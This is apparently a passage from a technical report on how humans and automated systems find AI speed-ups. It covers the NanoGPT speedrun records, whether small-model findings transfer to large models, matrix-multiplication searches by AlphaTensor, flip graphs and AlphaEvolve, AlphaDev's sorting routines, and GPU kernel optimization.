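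The time fell to 24.9 minutes in October 2024 with the first version of Muon, to 5.03 minutes that November and to just under 3 minutes in January 2025. By March 2026, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, 36 contributors had set 77 records and reduced the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* gives a later human record of 79.7 seconds and reports that an automated system from the company Recursive reached 77.5 seconds. (Earlier AI agents had struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints, as *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found.)

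The log has a brief description of each change, so the first 20 improvements, up to January 2025, can be sorted by type. The speed-ups in the table multiply to 15.3, the total for that period.

| Type of change | Records | Combined speed-up | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | 2 | 1.41 | Muon and a refined version of it |
| Systems | 3 | 1.33 | Sharing Muon's extra arithmetic among the GPUs; a newer version of the PyTorch software library |
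| Architecture | 4 | 1.31 | Separate tables for reading and predicting words; one attention layer fewer |
| Batch size | 1 | 1.02 | Smaller batches |
| Several types at once, or hard to classify | 10 | 6.1 | Rotary embeddings with a tuned learning rate; faster attention code with a longer context |

About two thirds of the speed-up, on a logarithmic scale, came from the last group, so the log can't show how much each type contributed overall. For example, the November 2024 record adopted FlexAttention, a library for fast attention code, and extended the context from 1,024 tokens to about 64,000. Together these changes reduced the time by 30%, but the log doesn't list their separate effects.

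*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay from the same project as Gundlach and colleagues' paper, assigns every record to a single category and finds that architecture contributed most. It also estimates that nearly all of the speed-up came from doing fewer arithmetic operations. Everything else, such as using the chips more fully, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. These figures are rough because AI models made the classifications and estimated the operations, but the log supports the general picture. By early 2025, training used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, nearly 14 times fewer, and the time had fallen 15-fold, so the time per token had hardly changed.

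That seems to contradict the table, where systems changes alone gave a factor of 1.33. Faster code probably made up for other changes that slowed each step down. Muon, for example, gets more out of each token but needs extra arithmetic, and sharing that arithmetic among the GPUs later reduced the total time by 14%. This saving was only possible because Muon had added the arithmetic, and it increased Muon's net benefit.

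Later records drew on both machine learning and engineering. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with rough estimates of the time each saved. By these estimates, ten changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved about 9 seconds. The split is again uncertain, because the three changes that saved the most were in the same submission. Two of them changed how the model reads text, and the third was a faster attention library.

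### Why the speedrun's gains always multiply

The speedrun looks like strong evidence for stacking because its gains multiply exactly to the total. They have to, whatever the changes do. Each speed-up is the old record time divided by the new one, and the times in between cancel:

(45 / 31.4) × (31.4 / 24.9) × (24.9 / 22.3) × … = 45 / latest time

Every change was tested on top of all the earlier ones and entered the log only if it still helped. If two changes each gave a factor of 1.2 alone but fixed the same fault, the log would show the full 1.2 for whichever came first and omit the other. METR points out that the log doesn't include failed attempts. It therefore can't show how many useful ideas failed because an earlier change had already fixed the same fault.

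The log is better evidence that improvements from different places can work together at all. METR split the 31-fold speed-up by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ones 3.0 and new inventions 1.6. The borrowed techniques include rotary embeddings and the squared activation that So and colleagues' search had found for Primer. Their inventors had developed them on different baselines, without knowing which other changes they would be combined with. Still, contestants picked the ones that helped, so the factor of 6.7 doesn't mean that an average published improvement would still help when combined with others.

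Researchers have built up training methods for image classifiers in a similar way. The changes in Yang and colleagues' fullest recipe together improved a design by over 3 points, but this doesn't show how much each would have contributed by itself.

Testing changes one after another is still a sensible way to search when gains don't fully stack, because each test already includes the interactions with earlier changes. Speedrun contestants found a long series of improvements this way, most of them small. Half of the first 20 gave a speed-up of less than 1.09 times. Contestants also revised earlier choices. One record halved a limit that an earlier record had placed on the size of the model's output scores, and others removed whole layers.

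The order of the tests matters, however, because a change that fails today may help after another change makes it usable. Suppose a team has 50 rejected ideas and retries them all after each of 20 accepted changes. That takes 1,000 runs, or about 50 hours at three minutes per run on one machine with eight GPUs. A team whose training runs last months can't do this and has to guess which rejected ideas to retry.

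## Do findings on small models hold for large ones?

A speedrun contestant can retest an idea in minutes, but developers of the largest models have to judge most ideas on much smaller ones. Even a smooth landscape is slow to search if every trial is a full-sized run. Hill-climbing through thirty independent yes-or-no choices takes 31 trials, which would last nearly eight years if each took three months and they ran one after another. If each trial used a thousandth of the computation, all 31 together would use about 3% as much as one full run.

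Developers usually increase weights and training tokens in proportion, so computation grows with the square of the model's size. A trial at one thousandth of the computation therefore uses a model about 32 times smaller, or roughly 3 billion weights for a planned model of 100 billion. By the same rule, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run with a billion weights takes as much computation as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Small trials are useful only if designs rank in roughly the same order on small models as on large ones.

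### When the curves cross

A comparison at one small size can mislead if one design improves faster with scale. Developers therefore often train each design at several sizes, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to the size they plan to build. A common formula is

L = E + A / C^α

where C is the computation, E is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and A and α are fitted constants. *ArchSpace* (2026), which describes a system for comparing language-model architectures, uses five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. One run at each budget adds up to 1.44 × 10^20 operations, about 1% of the typical budget for notable models in 2023.

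Suppose two designs have the same E, and c is the computation in units of 10^18 operations:

Design A: L − E = 2.0 / c^0.10

Design B: L − E = 2.2 / c^0.12

| Operations | Design A, loss above E | Design B, loss above E |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.000 | 2.200 |
| 10^20 | 1.262 | 1.266 |
| 10^22 | 0.796 | 0.729 |
| 10^24 | 0.502 | 0.419 |

Design A performs better at every budget up to 10^20 operations. The curves cross where c^0.02 = 1.1, at about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, and at 10^24 design A needs six times as much computation to match design B. Ranking the designs at a single small size would therefore have eliminated the one that is better at large scale. Fitted curves would show design B's steeper slope only if the measurements were precise, because the gap at 10^20 is 0.004.

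Real designs do change places in this way, as the Evolved Transformer and the ordinary transformer did in the tests by Tay and colleagues.

How well extrapolation works depends partly on the formula. *Skaling* (2026) reports a test on 112 expensive training runs that the researchers had left out of the fit. Their best formula predicted the losses with an average error of 0.60%, compared with about 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. In the 2021 comparison of transformer modifications, SwiGLU lowered the loss by 2.7% and RMSNorm by 0.9%. An error of 2.3% could therefore hide most useful changes, unless the errors for the two designs being compared are similar and cancel out.

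Longer extrapolations have also succeeded. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with 1,000 times less computation. It also notes that small runs alone can't establish that such a prediction will hold, so someone eventually has to train larger models to test it.

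### Small models need more tuning

Lourie and colleagues argue that small experiments have a poor reputation mainly because researchers tune them too little. They fitted curves to results from transformers with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 random combinations of hyperparameters per size, the results were too erratic for a reliable curve. A rough curve appeared with 64 combinations, but it was accurate only with 256.

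Larger models were easier to tune. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. By the random-search formula, you would need about 37 trials at the smaller size and 9 at the larger for a 95% chance of drawing at least one such combination.

This tuning uses up much of the computation saved by testing on small models. If each design needs 256 runs, each with one thousandth of the computation of a full run, the computation for one full run is enough to test about four designs instead of 1,000. Using much smaller models reduces the computation again, but the curves have to be extrapolated further.

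Lourie and colleagues tried their method on the question of whether a transformer should normalize before or after each layer, which had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. Their experiment used 1,535 runs, which together used about as much compute as five runs of a billion-weight model. Normalizing before each layer was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes tested, which agrees with current practice.

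The forecast for much larger models was less clear. When Lourie and colleagues fitted a separate E for each design, they predicted that normalizing after each layer would eventually do better, but when both designs shared one E, they predicted it never would. Small models provide little information about E, and estimates from different samples of runs varied wildly. A predicted crossing far beyond the data may therefore reflect the fit rather than the designs, so the researchers recommend relying mostly on comparisons near the sizes trained.

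### Carrying the learning rate over

Nobody can try hundreds of hyperparameter combinations at full size, so developers need a rule for adapting the best settings from small models to large ones. The learning rate is especially hard to carry over. In *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the best rate for a simple image classifier changed about tenfold as its layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units wide, and the narrow network's best rate worked very badly in the wide one.

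The cause is that each unit adds up contributions from all n units in the layer before it. With Adam, a training step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, because the gradient is calculated from those inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling:

change in a unit's output ≈ η × n × typical size of an input

If the width doubles and η stays the same, each step changes the output twice as much. Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal update parametrization, or μP, therefore divides the learning rate of these layers by the width. The layer that reads in the words keeps its original rate, because it doesn't have this problem and would learn too slowly at a lower one. μP also adjusts the output layer's starting weights and a scaling factor in attention. Every layer should then change by a similar amount per step at any width, which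 keeps the best base learning rate nearly constant.

*Tensor Programs V* reports two large tests of μP. In one, the researchers tried 256 combinations of hyperparameters on a model with 13 million weights and used the best for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. BERT-large reached a loss of 1.683 with these settings, compared with 1.731 with an established set, and the tuning took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. When the researchers copied settings without μP, training diverged.

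In the other test, they tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% of the computation used by the full training run. The result beat OpenAI's published model of that size and rivalled one twice as large. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tuning, though, because the new model also used relative positions and more precise arithmetic.

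Later work has found several limits:

- **Depth.** The theory covers only width. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a μP model that was much deeper than the one used for tuning learned too little from its training data.
- **Weight decay.** Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that weight changes line up with the inputs as μP assumes only briefly at the start of language-model training. For the rest of training, weight decay keeps the changes similar across widths, provided that developers raise its coefficient as μP lowers the learning rate.
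- **Training length.** Longer runs need a lower learning rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube-root rule, by which training for eight times as long halves the best rate.

μP may also not be the best method. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a formula to the best rates of models with 0.55 to 3 billion weights. They then trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The formula's learning rate gave consistently better benchmark results than an extended version of μP. In their formula the best rate is inversely proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.35, close to the cube-root rule.

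These disagreements are about how best to make the prediction. Both methods depend on the best learning rate changing regularly with scale. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports that, with μP, the best learning rate transferred reliably from a mixture-of-experts model with 5.6 billion weights to one with 20.7 billion. The learning rate matters for architecture search too, because a promising design can look bad at a larger size if its learning rate is wrong.

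### How often small models pick the winner

The broadest test of whether small-scale rankings hold at larger scale comes from research on training data. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights and with three random seeds. They ranked the collections by average accuracy on ten benchmarks, then counted how often the better of two collections at a small size was also better at the largest size.

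Models with 150 million weights ranked about 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance, using roughly 2% of the computation. A hill-climbing search that relied on this test would take a right step about four times out of five, and many of its mistakes would presumably be between collections of nearly equal quality. Scores at the largest size had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves across several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same computation. Fitted curves can in principle detect crossings, but noise in the fits seems to have cancelled that advantage here.

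The choice of measure made a large difference. A small model may fail nearly every programming problem, so its accuracy doesn't help compare training data. But it may still give the correct answer a slightly higher probability after training on better text. When Magnusson and colleagues used that probability, decisions about two programming benchmarks went from little better than chance to about 80% correct. For five benchmarks, more than 80% of decisions were right with 0.01% of the full computation, which allows 10,000 trials for the same computation as one full run. Using the probability did not improve decisions about two mathematics benchmarks.

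Whether findings on small models hold for large ones also depends on the small models' training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared dataset rankings from small and large models, drawing on more than 20,000 training runs. The correlation was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones.

No equally broad test exists for architectures and optimizers, but the comparison at Tencent and Muon's shrinking lead over AdamW suggest that small tests are better at finding changes that help than at predicting how much they will help. A change that helps only small models will fail in the next larger test, wasting some compute, but one that helps only large models may never get a larger test, so nobody learns that the small test was wrong.

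### From loss to benchmark scores

A good forecast of a model's loss may not predict what developers care about, which is what the model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, rose and then fell, or jumped suddenly.

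The text used to measure loss could even change which training data looked better. For a question-answering task, one collection seemed better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. The form of the test mattered too. Scores on a common-sense quiz rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used more answer choices.

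Lourie and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about changes to the model. They argue that if the training data stay the same, models with equal loss have about equal abilities, so researchers can compare architectures by loss without forecasting any benchmark. Their two designs fit this pattern on several tasks, but designs that differ more can depart from it, as MLP-Mixer did. Loss is therefore a safer guide for small changes to a transformer than for a search among dissimilar architectures.

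### What the experiments cost

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that only about 10% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and about 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

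These figures are rough, because the OpenAI total comes from press reports of documents for investors and Epoch AI had to guess the size and length of the training runs. Its estimates for GPT-4.5 alone range from $130 million to $1.2 billion. The other 90% also includes generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released, so not all of it went to searching for better designs. A dollar spent on experiments typically buys fewer operations than one spent on a final run, because chips sit idle between runs and when jobs fail.

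Even so, the search as a whole is still expensive, though small trials have made it possible to try many more designs. The remaining $4.5 billion would have paid for at most 9,000 experiments, each costing a thousandth as much as all the final runs together. If OpenAI had needed full-sized training to judge every idea, its whole budget would have covered only about ten rounds the size of those final runs.

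Whoever searches first bears much of this cost. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns which ideas worked could skip many of the experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this explanation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

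## What have machines found in matrix multiplication and sorting?

Machines have improved on human records in both matrix multiplication and sorting, including one record that had stood for more than fifty years. A computer can check a method for multiplying small matrices or sorting three numbers exactly, in a fraction of a second. Judging a neural network design takes at least one noisy training run, and the result may not hold for a larger model.

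### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The usual method combines each row of the first matrix with each column of the second. For two 2-by-2 matrices with entries a and b, the top right entry of the result is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. All four entries together take eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that needs only seven multiplications:

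| Products | Results |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ |
| m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ |
| m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

For example, m₃ + m₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves c₁₂.

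Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it doesn't help with a single pair of 2-by-2 matrices. It saves work on large matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. A program can cut each large matrix into four blocks, apply the method to the blocks, and compute each of the seven block products in the same way. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, ten rounds of halving lead to 7^10 multiplications (about 282 million) instead of 8^10 (about 1.07 billion). For N-by-N matrices, the number of multiplications grows as N^2.807 instead of N³, since log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807. The extra additions matter less as the matrices grow, because adding two such matrices takes only N² operations.

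The same recursion works for any method that multiplies n-by-n matrices with R multiplications, as long as it never swaps the order of a product (for blocks, AB and BA usually differ). The number of multiplications then grows as

N^(log_n R)

Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 7² = 49 multiplications, which gives the same exponent of 2.807. A method with 48 would lower it to 2.792, and one with 47 to 2.777.

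### A puzzle in three dimensions

Such methods are easier to search for when matrix multiplication is written as a three-dimensional array. With the entries of the first matrix, the second matrix and the result each numbered, the array has a 1 at position (i, j, k) if the product aᵢbⱼ is a term in cₖ, and a 0 otherwise. For 2-by-2 matrices the array has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 positions, eight of which contain a 1.

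A simple term is an array made from three lists of numbers u, v and w, with the value uᵢvⱼwₖ at position (i, j, k). It corresponds to one multiplication, where u and v give the combinations of entries to multiply and w gives the entries of the result that use the product. For Strassen's m₃, u gives a₁₁, v gives b₁₂ − b₂₂, and the product is added to c₁₂ and c₂₂, as given by w. Any R simple terms that add up to the whole array form a correct method with R multiplications.

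The smallest possible R is called the array's rank. Computers can quickly find the rank of a two-dimensional table, but the problem is NP-hard in three dimensions. Nobody knows the rank of the array even for multiplying 3-by-3 matrices. The best known method uses 23 multiplications, and mathematicians have proved only that at least 19 are necessary.

### AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned this puzzle into a game for a program called AlphaTensor. The game starts with the array. Each move subtracts one simple term and loses the player one point, and the aim is to reach an array of zeros in as few moves as possible. Most interesting cases allow more than 10^12 moves at each step. AlphaTensor uses a neural network to suggest moves and to estimate how many more terms an array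 will need, and it looks ahead from the most promising moves.

The DeepMind team trained the network on AlphaTensor's own games and on five million artificial examples, which were easy to make because adding up random simple terms gives an array with a known solution. Training took about a week on 64 TPU cores, while 1,600 other processes played games.

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every even number counts as 0 and every odd number as 1. The method relies on terms that appear twice cancelling out because 1 + 1 = 0, which doesn't happen with ordinary numbers. For ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor lowered the record for multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one from 80 multiplications to 76.

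It also showed that methods at the old record were not rare, by finding more than 14,000 distinct ways to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic. In the half century before that, people had found only one, which was Strassen's method applied twice.

### Random walks with the same results

Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) published the first response to AlphaTensor in the same month. *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}* (the letters are the initials of AlphaTensor's inventors) gives a method for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's. They found it by starting from AlphaTensor's method and changing it step by step. Starting from the standard 64-multiplication method for 4-by-4 matrices, they also found a 47-multiplication method different from AlphaTensor's.

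Their technique, which they explained in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022), needs no neural network. Suppose two products in a method share a factor p. The product p·q goes into results R, and p·q′ goes into results S. A flip replaces them with two others:

- p·(q + q′), which goes into R
- p·q′, which goes into S − R

A flip leaves the total unchanged, so the method is still correct, and it uses as many multiplications as before. After enough flips, some products may become redundant. For example, if a method contains a·b, a·b′ and a·(b + b′), the third is the sum of the first two, and a reduction removes it. The search makes random flips until a reduction becomes possible, applies it, and then continues.

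Reductions are much rarer than flips, but Kauers and Moosbauer found enough of them to match the best known method for every format with dimensions up to 5, and they set a new record in four cases. AlphaTensor's training to pick promising moves was therefore not essential for results this good, although the random walks came later and their inventors already knew that 47 multiplications were possible.

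Unlike the landscapes in architecture search, this one consists of wide plateaus, where every neighbor is equally good, joined by a few steps down to fewer multiplications. Hill-climbing that accepts only improvements would stop at once, but a walk that also accepts equally good methods can cross a plateau. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2* (2026) describes a move, added by later researchers, that temporarily makes a method longer. With this move, a walk can in principle get from any correct method to any other, and so escape any local optimum. Moosbauer and Poole shrank the space by restricting the walk to symmetric methods, and improved the records for 5-by-5 and 6-by-6 matrices.

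On a plateau, the number of flips available to a method gives some indication of whether it can be shortened. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports that methods with many available flips, typically 60 to 120 pairs of products, almost always got shorter with further search. A low number does not show that a method is optimal, since every attempt to improve some methods with few flips failed, yet those methods are not known to be optimal.

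### How AlphaEvolve works

DeepMind's next system used language models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe an evolutionary search through computer programs that runs in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that scores any program automatically.
2. The system picks a program from its database and writes a prompt containing it, along with other earlier programs and their scores.
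3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. A computer runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The result goes into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve uses a fast Gemini model for most proposals and a larger one that, according to Google DeepMind (2025), makes fewer but more insightful suggestions. A language model can make a sensible change to many lines at once, whereas the random mutations in AutoML-Zero usually changed a single instruction. Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of proposals are enough, compared with millions for an earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch. That makes it practical to spend around 100 hours of computing time scoring one program.

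For matrices, each program in the database searched for multiplication methods. The starting program filled the lists u, v and w with random numbers and used Adam to reduce the difference between the sum of the terms and the target array. A program's score depended on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and on how many of its random starts reached it. Because new records are rare, the second measure lets evolution make progress between them by favoring programs that reach the old record more reliably. Before counting a result, the evaluator rounded every number to the nearest whole or half, which removed any approximation error.

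The best search program came from 15 mutations that, among other changes, replaced Adam with AdamW, added random noise, and penalized numbers far from a multiple of one half. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the resulting programs matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix formats, beat it for 14, and fell short for the other two.

### Disputes over the 48th multiplication

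One of the 14 was a method for 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor's 47 had worked only modulo 2, so this was the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in ordinary arithmetic that a program could apply recursively. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but they don't work on blocks. The following identity shows why:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

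The last two products each depend on only one of the matrices, so a program can calculate them once per row or column and reuse them. For 4-by-4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. But multiplying out the right-hand side gives b₂a₂ instead of a₂b₂, which are equal for numbers but usually not for blocks.

AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Multiplying two of them takes at least three real multiplications, so for real matrices, 48 complex multiplications can be more work than 49 real ones. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a 48-multiplication method that avoids complex numbers. It also used a change of coordinates to convert AlphaEvolve's complex method for another format, 3-by-4 times 4-by-7, into one that uses only fractions.

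| Matrices | Standard method | Record before AlphaTensor | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 4 by 4, modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 (AlphaTensor, 2022) |
| 4 by 4, ordinary arithmetic | 64 | 49 | 48 (AlphaEvolve, 2025) |
| 5 by 5 | 125 | 98 | 93 (by 2025; AlphaEvolve only matched it) |

Random walks have continued to set records. Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, report improvements for about thirty formats. Such a walk can't find a method that divides by 2 if it works modulo 2, because 2 counts as 0 there. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) searched modulo 3 instead and found methods that require division by 2 for matrices with special patterns. These methods carry over to fractions and beat the paper's own results modulo 2.

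The lowest known number of multiplications for the 3-by-3 case is still 23. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) describes a large collection of different methods found by random walks, all with 23 multiplications. Either 23 is the minimum or a method with fewer is very hard to find, and random walks can't show which is true.

AlphaEvolve has also contributed to the theory of very large matrices, where mathematicians use more abstract constructions than a single small method. In 2022, the best proven bound on the matrix multiplication exponent was about 2.372. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve lowered the bound further by rewriting an optimization program that takes about five hours per run. A separate program then checked the result in exact fractions.

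### Shorter sorting routines

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, applied a similar approach to sorting. Standard sorting programs split a long list into short pieces and repeatedly call small routines to sort the pieces. DeepMind's AlphaDev built such routines one processor instruction at a time, with rewards for correct output and for short or fast code.

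| What the routine sorts | Instructions, human version | Instructions, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

AlphaDev removed one redundant instruction from the three-number routine. The routine first puts two of the numbers, B and C, in order, so that B ≤ C. The old version then calculated the smallest of A, B and C. Since C can't be smaller than B, the smaller of A and B is enough. Mankowitz and colleagues later proved by brute force, over about 10^32 programs, that no correct routine has fewer than 17 instructions, so no search could have shortened the old version by more than one instruction.

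The team also tried a much simpler method, which makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that help. It failed to find the best routines from scratch. When it started from a good human routine, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed lengths with less computation, although it tried far more programs. On routines for varying lengths, which have to branch, it got stuck near its starting point, and AlphaDev's code was faster. In the worst case, the simpler method tried 31 trillion programs, compared with 12 million for AlphaDev.

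Soon after publication, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos posted on social media that GPT-4, a general language model, could find the same removable instruction when given the existing code. This was an informal test on one short routine. Like the random changes, it started from a nearly optimal program, so the task was much easier than AlphaDev's. The two results suggest that the improvement was easy to find from the human version but very hard to find from an empty program.

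### Cheap and exact checks

All these searches rely on a fast, noise-free verifier. To check a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices, a computer adds up the terms and compares 4,096 entries with the target. A method that passes with 47 multiplications is better than one with 49, and nobody has to repeat the test with new random seeds. For sorting three numbers, AlphaDev's tests can cover every possible order. Another routine, which decodes a common data format, ran about three times as fast as the human version on single values, but its tests covered only 80 typical inputs, so passing them didn't prove the code correct.

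The solutions are also compact. A 47-multiplication method modulo 2 consists of 47 × 3 × 16 = 2,256 zeros and ones, and the best routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions. Even at these sizes, there are far too many candidates to try them all.

These searches had ways to make partial progress, which helped because an exact verifier alone doesn't make a search easy, however quickly it checks each candidate. A flip always turns one correct multiplication method into another, AlphaEvolve gave a higher score for reaching an old record more often, and AlphaDev could compare a routine's output with the correct order. Searches for network designs can use the last two ideas, but they have no quick step that is guaranteed to preserve a design's quality.

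### Fewer operations and faster programs

The verifiers for matrix methods count multiplications, and a lower count doesn't guarantee a faster program. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the 48-multiplication method to 204 other operations, such as additions. If a method for n-by-n matrices uses R multiplications and s other operations, the total for large matrices is roughly

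(1 + s / (R − n²)) × N^(log_n R)

This gives 7.375 × N^2.792 for the new method and 7 × N^2.807 for Strassen's. A later variant of Strassen's method needs only 15 additions, which lowers its total to 6 × N^2.807. The new method needs fewer operations than this variant only for matrices with more than about a million rows and a million columns. Even the total number of operations doesn't include the time a chip spends moving data.

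Fawzi and colleagues added measured running time to AlphaTensor's reward. They divided 8,192-by-8,192 matrices into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks and searched for the fastest method on an NVIDIA V100 GPU and on a Google TPU. The methods it found use 49 multiplications, the same number as two rounds of Strassen's algorithm, and more additions, but they ran faster because the compiler could merge the extra steps. A method tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

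The sorting results show the same gap between savings in operations and savings in time. AlphaDev's shortest routine for sorting up to five numbers has 45% fewer instructions than the human version. When the team had AlphaDev optimize for time instead, its best routine was about 6% faster than the human version.

The LLVM project added AlphaDev's fixed-length sorting routines to its standard C++ library, which millions of developers and programs rely on. This was the first change to that part of the code in over a decade. Sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. The removed instruction accounts for only part of the 70%, since the new code also avoids branches, which can slow a processor down. For five numbers, the team used a 43-instruction version instead of the 42-instruction one because it translated into faster C++.

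The record matrix methods have had less practical effect. The 47-multiplication method works only in arithmetic that tracks whether numbers are odd or even, so it is useless for neural networks. Optimized versions of the standard method are also generally faster for small matrices. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that algorithms were deployed across Google's infrastructure, but these came from other tasks, such as scheduling work in data centers and speeding up existing kernels.

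## How much faster have machines made AI's own code?

Most of the code that runs neural networks is designed to keep the chip busy, not to reduce the number of multiplications. AI systems can search for faster versions by rewriting a program and timing it. Reported speed-ups range from a few percent to more than fiftyfold, depending largely on how good the original code was.

### What a search can change in a kernel

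A kernel uses thousands of parallel threads to fetch numbers from memory, calculate with them and store the results. A GPU keeps most of its data in a large main memory, and each of its processing units also has a small, much faster memory. A kernel is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, and memory-bound if the chip mostly waits for data.

Tiling reduces the waiting by splitting matrices into blocks that fit in the fast memory. Calculating each entry of the product of two N-by-N matrices separately takes 2N fetches per entry, or 2N³ in total. With T-by-T tiles, each fetched number contributes to T entries, so

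fetches from main memory = 2N³ / T

Tiles of 128 by 128 therefore need 128 times fewer fetches. Larger tiles would save more, but they may not fit in the fast memory, and they divide the work into fewer pieces to spread across the chip. A search can also vary the timing of data transfers, for example by loading the next tile while the chip works on the current one.

Fusion combines several operations in one kernel. Suppose a network adds a number to every entry of an array, applies ReLU and then scales the result. Three separate kernels would each read and write the whole array, whereas a fused kernel reads and writes it only once, cutting memory traffic by two thirds.

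The fourth choice is the precision of the numbers. Numbers with fewer digits take up less memory, and recent NVIDIA GPUs have circuits, called Tensor Cores, that multiply them faster. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) say in *KernelBench-Verified* that one such format, TF32, can make matrix multiplication up to eight times as fast, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

People have sometimes taken years to find good combinations of these choices. FlashAttention, which calculates attention in tiles and never stores the full table of relevance scores, runs two to four times as fast as the standard method. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *KernelBench* that it appeared five years after the transformer, and that adapting it to NVIDIA's Hopper chips took until two years after the chips' release.

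### About a minute per trial

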